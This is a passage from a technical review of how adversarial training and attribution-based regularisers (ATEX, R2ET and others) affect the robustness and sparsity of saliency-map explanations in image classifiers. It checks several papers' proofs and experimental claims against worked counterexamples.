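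That step does not hold. Adding the same constant to every attribution changes their sum but not the softmax distribution, so the sums do not determine the sign of $L_{\mathrm{CACR}}$. Suppose an image has two pixels, with attributions $(0.8,0)$ for the correct class and $(0.1,0.1)$ for the wrong one. The sums are 0.8 and 0.2, as the argument requires. But the map for the wrong class is uniform, so its divergence is zero and $L_{\mathrm{CACR}}$ is −0.08. The regulariser is designed to push the model towards this situation, so the bound can fail where training succeeds. A weaker statement about the search does hold. The maximum of $L(x')+\|\mathrm{IG}^{L}(x\to x')\|_1$ is at least the maximum of $L(x')$, because the added term is never negative.

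Sarkar and colleagues also equate the IG from $x$ to $x'$ with the difference between two attributions that share a baseline. This is true for a linear function, but in general completeness guarantees only that the sums agree. In the logistic example with $x'=(0.9,0.6)$, the attributions from $x$ to $x'$ are $(0.041,0.021)$, while the difference between the attributions from $(0,0)$ is $(0.011,0.051)$. Both sum to $0.062$, but the first feature has the larger value in one and the second feature has the larger value in the other.

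Two of the same authors later criticised the whole approach. In *Empowering a Robust Model with Stable and Object-Aligned Explanations*, Gali, Sarkar and Balasubramanian found that models trained with the penalty of Chen and colleagues gave stable maps that often failed to line up with the object in the picture. They argue that this happens because penalising the size of attributions favours very sparse maps and can push the gradients towards zero. Overlap and rank correlation do not detect the misalignment, because they compare a map only with its perturbed version.

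Gali and colleagues proposed multiplying the overlap by the map's agreement with a reference map. This lowered the score for the penalty of Chen and colleagues from 72 to 51 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, still above adversarial training at 46, and from 72 to 58 on MNIST, below adversarial training at 63. However, the reference maps came from an adversarially trained model, so adversarial training had perfect agreement by construction. The lower scores show that the penalty produces different maps from adversarial training, but not which maps are more faithful.

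## What adversarial training on predictions does to explanations

For one-layer models, adversarial training is equivalent to a penalty on attributions. In a deep network, its objective involves only the prediction loss, so it can affect explanations only through that loss. With small perturbation budgets, it mainly affects the size of the gradient and has much less effect on how fast the gradient changes.

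### Expanding the adversarial loss

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the input $x$, and let $H_L$ be the matrix of its second derivatives. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_L\,\delta .$$

The attacker picks $\delta$ to make this as large as possible. The largest value of $g^\top\delta$ within the budget is $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. So

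$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)= L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|g\|_*+O(\varepsilon^2).$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual. The dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, because an attacker who can move every feature by $\varepsilon$ moves each one in the direction that raises the loss, and the effects add up. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state this result as a lemma in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, and deduce that training on an equal mix of clean and attacked examples is equivalent, to first order, to adding $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\|g\|_*$ to the loss. The one-term approximation of IG produced the same kind of gradient penalty.

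In the toy model $f=1+2x_1+x_2+10x_1x_2$, with logistic loss and "approve" as the correct answer, the loss gradient at $(0,0)$ is $(-0.538,-0.269)$, so its $\ell_1$ norm is 0.807. With a budget of 0.1 per feature, moving to $(-0.1,-0.1)$ raises the loss by 0.058. The first-order term for this move is 0.081 and the second-order term is −0.018. With a budget of 0.01, the two terms are 0.0081 and −0.0002, so curvature hardly matters.

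Mehrpanah and colleagues describe adversarial training as a penalty based on a finite-difference estimate of curvature. The expansion gives this description only limited support, because for small budgets the increase in loss comes mostly from the slope. Curvature also enters only through the number $\delta^\top H_L\delta$, in the direction chosen by an attacker targeting the prediction. An attacker targeting the saliency map can use any direction in which the Hessian turns the gradient, such as the one that swapped the toy model's two features without changing the loss.

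Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that higher-order terms can dominate unless the budget is tiny, although the first-order term accounted for most of the damage in their experiments. They also found that gradient norms differed strikingly between training and test images, so a network with small gradients on its training data may not have small gradients on new inputs.

### Why a small gradient is not a stable one

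A penalty on the gradient's length does not constrain its direction. Suppose an attack can change a saliency map from $(2,1)$ to $(1,2)$ before training, and from $(0.02,0.01)$ to $(0.01,0.02)$ after it. Training reduces the distance the attack moves the map from 1.41 to 0.014, but the attack still reverses the ranking. Top-k overlap does not depend on scale, so it would show no improvement.

Robust predictions and stable explanations do not guarantee each other, as variants of the toy model showed. In the first of two extreme cases, a linear classifier has 100 features, each with a weight of 1, and the input has a score of 5. The saliency map is a list of 100 ones at every input, so no attack can change it. But if an attacker lowers every feature by 0.05, the 100 small changes add up to bring the score down to zero, and slightly larger changes flip the prediction.

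Real networks start out with a similar weakness. Common initialisation schemes give each weight of a unit with $d$ inputs a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, so the sum of the absolute weights grows like $\sqrt d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradient grows at the same rate in a wide class of ReLU networks at initialisation, almost regardless of architecture.

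For the opposite case, take a model with one feature and the score

$$f(x)=1+0.01\,\sin(x/0.001).$$

The function $1 + 0.01\sin(x/0.001)$ stays between 0.99 and 1.01, so no perturbation of any size can flip the prediction. Its slope is $10\cos(x/0.001)$, which can swing from +10 to −10 when the input moves by about 0.003, and its second derivative reaches 10,000.

The ripple also shows how the first-order argument can fail. Where the slope is 10, the first-order estimate of the output change for a budget of 0.1 is 1, but the largest possible change from that point is 0.01. Adversarial training with this budget would therefore do almost nothing to remove the ripple, while a direct penalty on the gradient would strongly discourage it. A small change in output within the budget limits the average slope over that distance, but not the slope at each point. IG is less affected by the ripple because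 it averages the slope along a path. With a baseline of zero, the ripple adds at most 0.01 to the feature's score.

### Curvature in trained networks

Trained networks need not behave like the ripple. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured the curvature of the loss before and after adversarial training. They took ordinary ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and trained them for another 10 to 20 passes over adversarial examples. They then estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss at 100 test images, comparing gradients a finite distance apart to avoid the zero Hessian of a ReLU network. The extra training greatly reduced the curvature on both datasets.

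Attacks on the CIFAR-10 network confirm that its loss became closer to linear. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction of the sign of the gradient, which is the best attack if the loss is exactly linear. With a budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, the original network kept 38.0 per cent accuracy against FGSM but only 0.2 per cent against PGD with 20 steps. After the extra training, it kept 61.0 per cent against FGSM and 56.9 per cent against PGD, so the additional steps helped the attacker very little.

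Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derived a reason for the connection. Suppose a quadratic approximation of the loss is exact, the loss must rise by $c$ to flip the prediction, and $\nu$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Then the shortest perturbation that flips the prediction has an $\ell_2$ length of at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

With $\|g\|=c=1$, this guaranteed distance is 1 when the curvature is close to zero and 0.5 when $\nu=4$. At a fixed slope, lower curvature therefore protects the prediction, and adversarial training with a large enough budget encourages lower curvature. In a further test with a budget of 8, a ResNet-18 trained with a direct penalty on curvature reached 36.3 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 43.7 per cent for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training.

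This probably explains much of the improvement in top-k overlap from adversarial training in the 2019 experiments on attribution penalties. It is still indirect evidence about explanations, because the loss and the score can have different curvature. For example, a linear model with logistic loss has a curved loss but a constant saliency map.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, tried to change the stability of explanations without changing the robustness of predictions. They added a term to adversarial training that either penalised or rewarded changes in the attribution under random noise. They then attacked each image to make its attribution resemble that of a target image, and treated a larger remaining distance between the two attributions as a sign of a more robust explanation.

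For a small network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was about 35 per cent in every version. The attack reduced the distance (in units of $10^{-7}$) from 16.9 to 6.9 with adversarial training alone, from 3.6 to 1.3 with the penalty and from 19.0 to 7.6 with the reward. Chen and colleagues concluded from the final distances that penalising changes in the explanation makes it less robust. However, the reductions were 59, 64 and 60 per cent, so by this relative measure the three models were about equally stable.

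In other cases, models with similarly robust predictions differed in how easily an attacker could move their explanations. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the attack closed 33 per cent of the gap with the penalty and 48 per cent with the reward. On MNIST, it closed 36 and 12 per cent. Accuracy under attack differed by less than three points in each pair. These results do not show that penalising changes in the explanation generally makes it less stable.

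### How adversarial training shrinks weak features

Adversarial training also tends to make attributions sparse, which means that they concentrate on a few features. Chalasani and colleagues proved a result of this kind for one-layer models. Under the assumptions of the earlier equivalence theorem, the adversarial loss is $g(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y\langle w,x\rangle)$, where $g$ is now the convex loss function. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 therefore changes the weight of feature $i$ by

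$$\Delta w_i=g'(\cdot)\,\big(y\,x_i-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\big).$$

The $yx_i$ part pushes the weight in the direction in which the feature agrees with the label. The other part pulls the weight towards zero by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, however useful the feature is.

The theorem bounds the average of this step over the data. It assumes that each feature has been shifted so that its means in the two classes are equal and opposite. The strength of feature $i$ is $a_i=\mathbb E[y\,x_i]$. If the feature is independent of the others given the label, the average step of its weight $w_i$ away from zero is at most $\overline{g'}\,(a_i\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)-\varepsilon)$, where $\overline{g'}\ge 0$ is the average slope of the loss. The full theorem gives the same bound for a weighted average over a group of features.

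With a budget of 0.1, a feature with a positive weight and a strength of 0.02 has a bound of $-0.08\,\overline{g'}$, so its weight shrinks on average. A feature with a positive weight and a strength of 0.5 has a bound of $0.4\,\overline{g'}$, so its weight can grow, and it does grow at about that rate when all the weights in its group are close to zero. The theorem covers one step from the current weights, not the weights at the end of training.

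In a one-layer model, a feature with zero weight also has an IG score of zero, so sparse weights produce sparse attributions. Chalasani and colleagues tested how far this extends, measuring sparsity with the Gini index, which runs from 0 for an even spread to nearly 1 when a single feature gets all the credit. They compared adversarial training to an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights, a standard way to make weights sparse. The table gives the changes relative to ordinary training, with IG as the attribution.

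| Data | Model | Gini gain, adversarial training | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, $\ell_1$ penalty | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.06 | 0.8 points | 0.004 | 0.4 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.06 | 4.7 points | 0.008 | 3.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | 0.081 | 0.57 points | 0.022 | 1.51 points |
| Mushroom | Logistic regression | 0.06 | 2.5 points | 0.06 | 2.6 points |
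| Spambase | Logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.9 points | 0.15 | 0.1 points |

For logistic regression, adversarial training and the penalty on the weights made attributions about equally sparse, as the theory suggests. In the deep networks, the penalty had little effect on sparsity but adversarial training still made attributions sparser, so shrinking weights cannot fully explain its effect there.

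### The limit theorem for two-layer networks

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer an explanation in terms of gradients instead of weights. They consider two classes, with labels 0 and 1. The attacker tries to raise the output $f$ on examples with label 0 and to lower it on the others. For each example, they measure the largest harmful change per unit of budget:

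$$\frac{\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}f(x+\delta)-f(x)}{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for label 0,}\qquad \frac{f(x)-\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}f(x+\delta)}{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for label 1.}$$

The average of these quantities is the nonlocal total variation, $\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f)$. Training then minimises the ordinary risk plus $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f)$.

If the loss is the absolute error $|f(x)-y|$ and the outputs lie between 0 and 1, this objective is exactly adversarial training. An example with label 0 has a clean loss of $f(x)$ and an adversarial loss of $\max f(x+\delta)$, and it contributes the difference to the extra term. The same holds for label 1 with the signs reversed. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the objective is closely related to adversarial training but not identical to it.

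As the budget shrinks, the largest change in the output per unit of budget approaches the dual norm of the gradient. The total variation therefore approaches the average of $\|\nabla f(x)\|_*$ over the data. This is the first-order term from the expansion, with the output in place of the loss.

The theorem describes what happens to the best two-layer ReLU network as the number of examples $n$ grows. The training objective also includes weight decay, a penalty of $\lambda_n$ times half the sum of the squared weights. The budget $\varepsilon_n$ and the weight decay both shrink to zero while the number of hidden neurons $m_n$ grows, at rates that satisfy

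$$\frac{\log^{3/2}n}{\varepsilon_n\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon_n\sqrt{m_n}}\to0,\qquad \frac{\lambda_n}{\varepsilon_n}\to\alpha,\quad 0<\alpha<\infty .$$

With probability one, some subsequence of the trained networks then converges to a function that has the lowest possible risk and, among all such functions, minimises

$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,d\mu(x)+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}.$$

The integral averages over the data distribution $\mu$. The Barron semi-norm $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ is the smallest weight-decay penalty with which a network of unlimited width can represent $f$. The theorem assumes that some function with a finite semi-norm attains the lowest risk, and that the data have a continuous density that is positive throughout a bounded region. The loss must also meet mild conditions, which cross-entropy does when both classes occur.

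In this limit, adversarial training breaks ties between equally accurate models. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it penalises the gradient's dual norm, $\ell_1$, which favours gradients concentrated in a few features. For example, a gradient of $\ell_2$ length 1 over 100 features has an $\ell_1$ norm of 1 if all the slope is in one feature, but 10 if every feature has a slope of 0.1. The same $\ell_\infty$ attack therefore does ten times as much damage in the second case. An $\ell_2$ penalty is the same for both gradients, so it gives no reason to expect sparsity.

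Lunk and colleagues illustrate the tie-breaking with points in a square. Both labels are equally likely in the central part, so all decision boundaries there are equally accurate. Ordinary training produced a ragged boundary. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, adversarial training and the total-variation objective both produced boundaries with long stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient involves only one feature. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the boundaries ran roughly along the diagonal.

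The theorem is of little use for training sets of realistic size. Lunk and colleagues give $m_n=n$ and $\varepsilon_n=\lambda_n=n^{-1/3}$ as an example of rates that satisfy its condition. With these rates, the condition's first term, which must go to zero, is still about 5.9 for 50,000 examples and falls below 1 only at about 25 trillion. The theorem also requires weight decay to remain comparable to the budget, and it covers only networks with one hidden layer.

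Weight decay also matters for stability, because it can rule out ripples that the adversarial term barely penalises. As the ripple shows, two functions can have similar outputs without having similar gradients. But in a two-layer ReLU network with one input, the weight-decay penalty before multiplying by $\lambda_n$ is at least the total change in slope, so reproducing the ripple over an interval of length 1 would require a penalty of about 6,400.

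### Measured sparsity

Lunk and colleagues also tested deep networks that the theorem does not cover. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from five random starting points and used pre-trained ResNet-50 models on ImageNet. On both datasets, models trained with larger $\ell_\infty$ budgets had sparser gradients. Even small budgets substantially reduced the $\ell_1$ norm and increased sparsity, with accuracy close to that of ordinary training.

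One of their measures is the share of gradient entries below a threshold, which also rises if the whole gradient merely shrinks. The other, Hoyer sparsity, does not depend on scale:

$$\frac{\sqrt d-\|v\|_1/\|v\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}.$$

The sparsity measure is 0 when all $d$ entries of the map $v$ have the same absolute size and 1 when only one entry is non-zero. It showed the same trend on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Training the CIFAR-10 network against an $\ell_2$ attacker instead did not increase it, and neither did weight decay alone. This is good evidence that the shape of the attacker's budget causes the sparsity.

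The effect can be modest, however. For two-layer networks that distinguish frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, Hoyer sparsity was 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the total-variation objective. A map with 3,072 entries would score 0.12 if its magnitude were spread evenly over about 2,390 of them, and 0.20 if it were spread evenly over about 1,980. Independent Gaussian noise would score about 0.21. On ImageNet, most gradient entries in the adversarially trained network were very close to zero, but few were exactly zero.

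### Sparse maps can still be unstable

The function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ has a perfectly sparse saliency map wherever the two features differ, but the map jumps from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ when $x_2$ overtakes $x_1$. A two-layer ReLU network can represent this function with small weights, so weight decay does not rule it out. By contrast, a linear model with 100 equal weights has a map that is as spread out as possible and never changes.

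Bhusal and colleagues measured the sparsity and stability of saliency maps on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. When they added random noise that left the predicted class unchanged, the maps of adversarially trained models kept more of their visual structure. They also used relative output stability, which divides the relative change in a map by the change in the model's outputs, so lower values are better. But by this measure, adversarial training made the maps less stable on all three datasets.

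| Data | Gini index, ordinary | Gini index, adversarial | Relative output stability, ordinary | Relative output stability, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 11.03 | 13.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 2.33 | 2.55 |
| ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 2.74 | 2.88 |

IG scores moved in the same directions. Part of the apparent loss of stability may come from the measure, which divides the change in the map by the change in outputs. Adversarial training reduces the change in outputs, so the ratio can rise even if the map changes no more than before. Sparse maps also have many entries close to zero, where a tiny absolute change is a large relative one. The result therefore shows that explanations became less stable relative to the change in outputs, but not that an attacker with a fixed budget could move them further.

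Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate saliency maps from 1 to 5, and the students gave higher ratings to the sparser maps produced by adversarial training. The average rating for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision rose from 2.08 with ordinary training to 2.99 with adversarial training. The average for trust in the classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08. Some participants described the adversarially trained maps as sharper but incomplete. A separate test measured faithfulness by removing highly scored pixels and recording the loss of accuracy. On this test, adversarial training improved IG on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette but made little difference on Fashion-MNIST.

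### ATEX and the claim that unstable explanations signal more attacks

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* that stabilising explanations first should make adversarial training more effective, because if an explanation is unstable, an attacker can probably change the prediction by moving the input in several directions. Their method, Adversarial Training on Explanations (ATEX), controls explanations through the model's predictions, so it avoids the second derivatives that attribution penalties need.

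A change in the overall scale of a saliency map does not count as instability here, because it leaves the relative importance of the features unchanged. A function of the form $\sigma(\phi^\top x)$, with a fixed vector $\phi$ and an increasing curve $\sigma$, is stable in this sense because its gradient can change in size but always points along $\phi$.

ATEX fine-tunes a copy of an existing model towards this form. For each training input, it computes an explanation, averaged over noisy copies of the input to reduce noise. It moves the input a short distance in the direction of the explanation and records the original model's prediction there. It then moves the input in a random direction perpendicular to the explanation and trains the copy to give the recorded prediction at the new point.

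In the toy model, the saliency map at $(0,0)$ is $(2,1)$, so the perpendicular direction is $(1,-2)$. A step of length 0.1 in that direction leads to about $(0.045,-0.089)$, where the score is 0.96. ATEX would train the copy to keep the score at 1. The difference of 0.04 comes entirely from the interaction term, so removing the difference reduces the curvature that let an attacker swap the two features.

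But matching outputs does not guarantee matching slopes. A ripple of height 0.01 would add very little to the ATEX loss and could still reverse the saliency map.

Tang and colleagues tested ATEX on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST against an otherwise similar softplus network. On Fashion-MNIST, they used an attack that suppressed the most important pixels. At the smallest budget, 0.02, the top-k overlap was 75 per cent with ATEX and 67 per cent without it. At a budget of 0.08, the overlaps were 70 and 48 per cent. The ATEX model's accuracy was 88.4 per cent at the smaller budget and 87.0 per cent at the larger one. ATEX also did better in almost every other comparison, but on MNIST its overlap was lower, 70 against 73 per cent, when a small targeted attack tried to highlight a chosen region. Tang and colleagues did not compare ATEX with adversarial training as a way to stabilise explanations.

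Their argument about predictions rests on a short proposition. Let $f_c$ be the model's probability for class $c$, and take $c$ as the label in the cross-entropy loss $-\log f_c$. The gradient of that loss is

$$\nabla_x L=-\frac{1}{f_c(x)}\,\nabla_x f_c(x).$$

An FGSM step without its sign operation therefore points in the opposite direction to the saliency map. For example, if the probability is 0.8 and the map is $(0.2,0.1)$, the step is proportional to $(-0.25,-0.125)$. Tang and colleagues infer that if the map changes direction near an input, the attack does too, and adversarial training then has to defend against several attacks.

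The proposition is correct, but it does not fully support the inference. It gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest at one point, but not how far the loss rises or whether the prediction flips. In the ripple example, the direction reverses every 0.003 yet no attack can succeed, while in the linear example it never changes and an attack succeeds with a budget just over 0.05. The exact match also depends on taking the gradient of the probability. If the explanation uses the class score before the softmax, the loss gradient also involves the other classes' scores and need not be parallel to the map.

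To test the claim, Tang and colleagues ran ATEX for different numbers of iterations on a trained classifier. After each iteration, they fine-tuned the classifier on the original images and 50,000 FGSM examples with a budget of 0.1, then attacked it again with FGSM. More iterations of ATEX led to higher accuracy under attack on both datasets. This fits their claim, but the gain may not have come from more stable explanations, because ATEX also trains the model to keep its predictions steady on perturbed inputs.

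A more serious limitation is that Tang and colleagues used FGSM, a single-step attack, both to train the models and to test them. Robustness to a single step can disappear when the attacker takes more steps, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

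## Protecting the top-ranked features, and the min-max problem behind it

Even if a model has small or sparse gradients, an attacker may still be able to change which features rank highest. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen and colleagues introduce R2ET (Robust Ranking Explanation via Thickness), which trains directly for a stable top k. It adds two terms to the prediction loss, one to widen the gaps between the top features and the rest, and one to reduce curvature. The paper also states that minimising this loss is equivalent to solving a min-max problem, which would mean R2ET could achieve the same result as a kind of adversarial training with less computation. The proof supports a weaker claim, and its adversary attacks the feature ranking, not the prediction.

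### Ranking thickness

The attribution $I(x)$ here is the saliency map of the probability that the model gives to its predicted class. Number the $n$ features so that their scores run from highest to lowest at the original input. The gap between features $i$ and $j$ is

$$h(x,i,j)=I_i(x)-I_j(x).$$

At the original input the gap is positive whenever $i$ comes before $j$. An attack that swaps the two features makes it negative.

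Pairwise ranking thickness is the average gap in the neighbourhood of $x$. It takes a perturbed input $x'$ from some distribution $\mathcal D$, averages the gap along the straight line from $x$ to $x'$, and then averages over all such inputs:

$$\Theta_{ij}=\mathbb E_{x'\sim\mathcal D}\left[\int_0^1 h\big(x+t(x'-x),\,i,j\big)\,dt\right].$$

The distribution can be random noise or the output of an attack. Top-k ranking thickness is the average over every pair of a top feature and a lower one:

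$$\Theta_k=\frac{1}{k(n-k)}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}\Theta_{ij}.$$

Like top-$k$ overlap, it ignores the order within the top $k$. Chen and colleagues mention variants that account for position, modelled on measures that search engines use, but leave them for later work.

*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, first defined thickness as a probability, the share of the path on which feature $i$ scores at least as high as feature $j$. A value of 1 means that the pair never swaps. But this share changes in jumps, as top-k overlap does, and smoothing the jumps with an S-shaped curve can make the gradients vanish. Averaging the gap between the two scores avoids both problems.

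The average gap is harder to interpret, however. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the thickness by 10 but doesn't change the ranking. The average can also be positive when two features have swapped ranks. In the toy model $f=1+2x_1+x_2+10x_1x_2$, the scores at $(0,0)$ are $(2,1)$, so the gap is 1. At $(0.08,-0.08)$ the scores are $(1.2,1.8)$, so the gap is −0.6. The gap falls steadily along the path between these points, so its average is still positive, at 0.2.

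### A lower bound from the gap and the curvature

Training on thickness directly would mean sampling many neighbours and many points on the way to each. Chen and colleagues replace it with a bound that they can compute at $x$ alone. Let $H_i$ be row $i$ of the input Hessian, which is the gradient of the score $I_i$. To first order, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the gap to

$$h(x+t\delta,i,j)\approx h(x,i,j)+t\,\delta^\top(H_i-H_j).$$

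Averaging over the path replaces $t$ with one half. The worst perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ points in the direction opposite to $H_i-H_j$, which gives

$$\Theta_{ij}\ \ge\ h(x,i,j)-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|H_i-H_j\|.$$

In the toy model the two rows are $(0,10)$ and $(10,0)$, and their difference has length 14.1. With a budget of 0.1, the lower bound on thickness is $1-0.71=0.29$, but the gap at the end of the worst path is $1-1.41=-0.41$. A positive lower bound on thickness therefore does not guarantee that the ranking stays the same. The bound uses only half of $\varepsilon$ because thickness averages the gap along the path. A guarantee for every perturbed input needs the full $\varepsilon$, as in the certified radius that Chen and colleagues derive separately.

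Their proposition states the bound as an inequality, but the proof contains the approximation above. The bound is exact if the Hessian is constant, as it is in the toy model. It also holds for other smooth models if $\|H_i-H_j\|$ stands for its largest value anywhere within the budget. With the value at $x$ alone it can fail. Take

$$f(x)=(0.3-10x_3^2)\,x_1$$

at the origin. The scores are $(0.3,0,0)$ and every second derivative is zero, so the bound says that the thickness is at least 0.3 whatever the budget. Moving $x_3$ to 0.3 lowers the score of the first feature to −0.6 while the others stay at zero, and the average gap along that path is zero.

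There is also an upper bound, $h(x,i,j)+\varepsilon(L_i+L_j)$, where $L_i$ is the greatest length of row $i$ within the budget. If the Hessian vanishes throughout the neighbourhood, both bounds equal $h(x,i,j)$. With little curvature, then, the gap at $x$ is a good estimate of the thickness, which gives Chen and colleagues a reason to penalise the Hessian besides the usual one of smoothing the model. Reducing curvature is not enough by itself, though, because two features with nearly equal scores can still swap after a very small change.

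The bound contains only differences between rows of the Hessian, but R2ET penalises the whole Hessian. In the 2022 version, Chen and colleagues explain that removing the difference for every pair of a top and a lower feature would make all the rows equal. Because the Hessian is symmetric, all its entries would then be equal too. They consider this infeasible, but it is possible, though restrictive. The function $2x_1+x_2+5(x_1+x_2)^2$ has a Hessian with 10 in every entry, and a change in the input moves both scores by the same amount, so the gap between them is always 1. A penalty on the full Hessian discourages this harmless curvature as well as the harmful kind. It still controls the differences because $\|H_i-H_j\|\le\sqrt2\,\|H\|$, and the two sides are equal in the original toy model, where $\|H\|=10$.

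The derivation also works for other smooth attributions if the gradient of each score replaces $H_i$. Chen and colleagues' formula for IG is less reliable because it equates an average along the path from a zero baseline with half the value at the input. In a linear model the gradient is constant along the path, so the average is the full value, not half.

### The R2ET loss

The training objective is

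$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_x\left[L_{\mathrm{cls}}(x)-\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}h(x,i,j)+\lambda_2\|H(x)\|\right],$$

where $L_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the prediction loss. With $\lambda_1=0$ it becomes the Hessian penalty that Dombrowski and colleagues had proposed, and with $\lambda_2=0$ it only widens the gaps.

Suppose that three features have scores $(0.8,0.5,0.1)$ and that $k=1$. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.7, which sum to 1.0. There is no need to compute them one by one. The top feature appears in two gaps with a plus sign, and each lower feature appears in one with a minus sign, so the sum is $2(0.8)-0.5-0.1=1.0$. In general,

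$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}h(x,i,j)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}l_i I_i(x),\qquad l_i=\begin{cases}n-k & \text{if } i\le k,\\ -k & \text{if } i>k.\end{cases}$$

For a 784-pixel MNIST image with $k=50$, this replaces 36,700 gaps with one weighted sum, in which each top pixel has weight 734 and each other pixel has weight −50.

The sum can hide a narrow gap. Scores of $(0.8,0.79,-0.19)$ also give a total of 1.0, but an attacker needs to close a gap of only 0.01. Training can raise the total by widening gaps that were already safe. A variant called R2ET-mm addresses this by comparing only $k$ distinct pairs close to the boundary between the top $k$ and the rest. In the example, it would use the gap of 0.01 and ignore the gap of 0.99.

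When Chen and colleagues train a model from scratch, the loss is designed to preserve the feature ranking from the previous iteration. When they retrain an existing model, the loss is designed to preserve that model's ranking. The gap term thus reinforces whichever features already rank highest, and the loss does not test whether the task requires them.

R2ET is attractive because it adds little computation, which Chen and colleagues measure in backward passes, the computations that produce gradients in a neural network. Optimising thickness directly takes at least $2M_1M_2$ passes per example, for $M_1$ sampled neighbours and $M_2$ points on each path, so ten of each would require at least 200. R2ET uses one pass for the weighted sum of scores and two to estimate the Hessian norm by comparing the gradients at $x$ and at a nearby point. Chen and colleagues count only two extra passes in total,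 presumably because both terms can use the gradient at $x$. They contrast this with the 40 search steps per example in earlier adversarial training for attributions.

The estimate of the Hessian norm is rough because a single comparison measures only how much the Hessian stretches one direction. For a small step, the estimate can be too low but not too high. For example, if the Hessian is diagonal with entries 10 and 0, a step along the second feature gives an estimate of 0, though the true norm is 10.

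Both extra terms grow in proportion to the scores. If the gap term outweighs the Hessian term, scaling up the whole saliency map lowers the loss further. Since the outputs are probabilities between 0 and 1, the slopes cannot stay large over a long distance, but they can be large near the training inputs. Adversarial training on predictions favours smaller scores instead. Doubling the scores $(0.8,0.5,0.1)$ doubles the summed gap from 1 to 2, but with a budget of 0.1 per feature, it also doubles the first-order fall in the class probability that an attacker can cause, from 0.14 to 0.28.

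### The claimed equivalence

Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe R2ET as having the same goal as adversarial training. In a workshop version, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ranking Explanations*, wrote that it "has the same effect". The basis for both statements is a proposition that minimising the R2ET loss is equivalent to

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{(\delta_{ij})\in\mathcal M}\ \mathbb E_x\left[L_{\mathrm{cls}}(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}h(x+\delta_{ij},i,j)\right].$$

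Each pair of features has its own perturbation $\delta_{ij}$, and the set $\mathcal M$ limits them jointly. The prediction loss is computed at the clean input $x$, so this adversary can only shrink the gaps between scores. Even a perfect solution to this problem would not train the model to keep its predictions under attack. The most similar method above is Ivankay and colleagues' AAT, which also adds a worst-case attribution penalty to the clean loss.

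The proof follows a theorem about support vector machines, which are linear classifiers with weights $w$ and an intercept $b$. They use the hinge loss, $\max(1-y(\langle w,x\rangle+b),0)$, which is zero when an example is on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, let an adversary move all the training examples but limited the sum of the distances to $c$. They proved that, if no linear classifier can separate the two classes,

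$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\ \sum_i \mathrm{hinge}(x_i-\delta_i)=\sum_i\mathrm{hinge}(x_i)+c\,\|w\|_* .$$

Moving one example by a distance $r$ raises its loss by at most $r\|w\|_*$, so an adversary with a total budget of $c$ can raise the total loss by at most $c\|w\|_*$. It reaches that limit by using the whole budget on a misclassified example, and inseparable data always contain one. Minimising the worst-case loss is therefore exactly equivalent to minimising the original loss plus an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights, $c\|w\|_*$. For example, with $w=(3,4)$, Euclidean distance and $c=0.1$, the penalty is 0.5.

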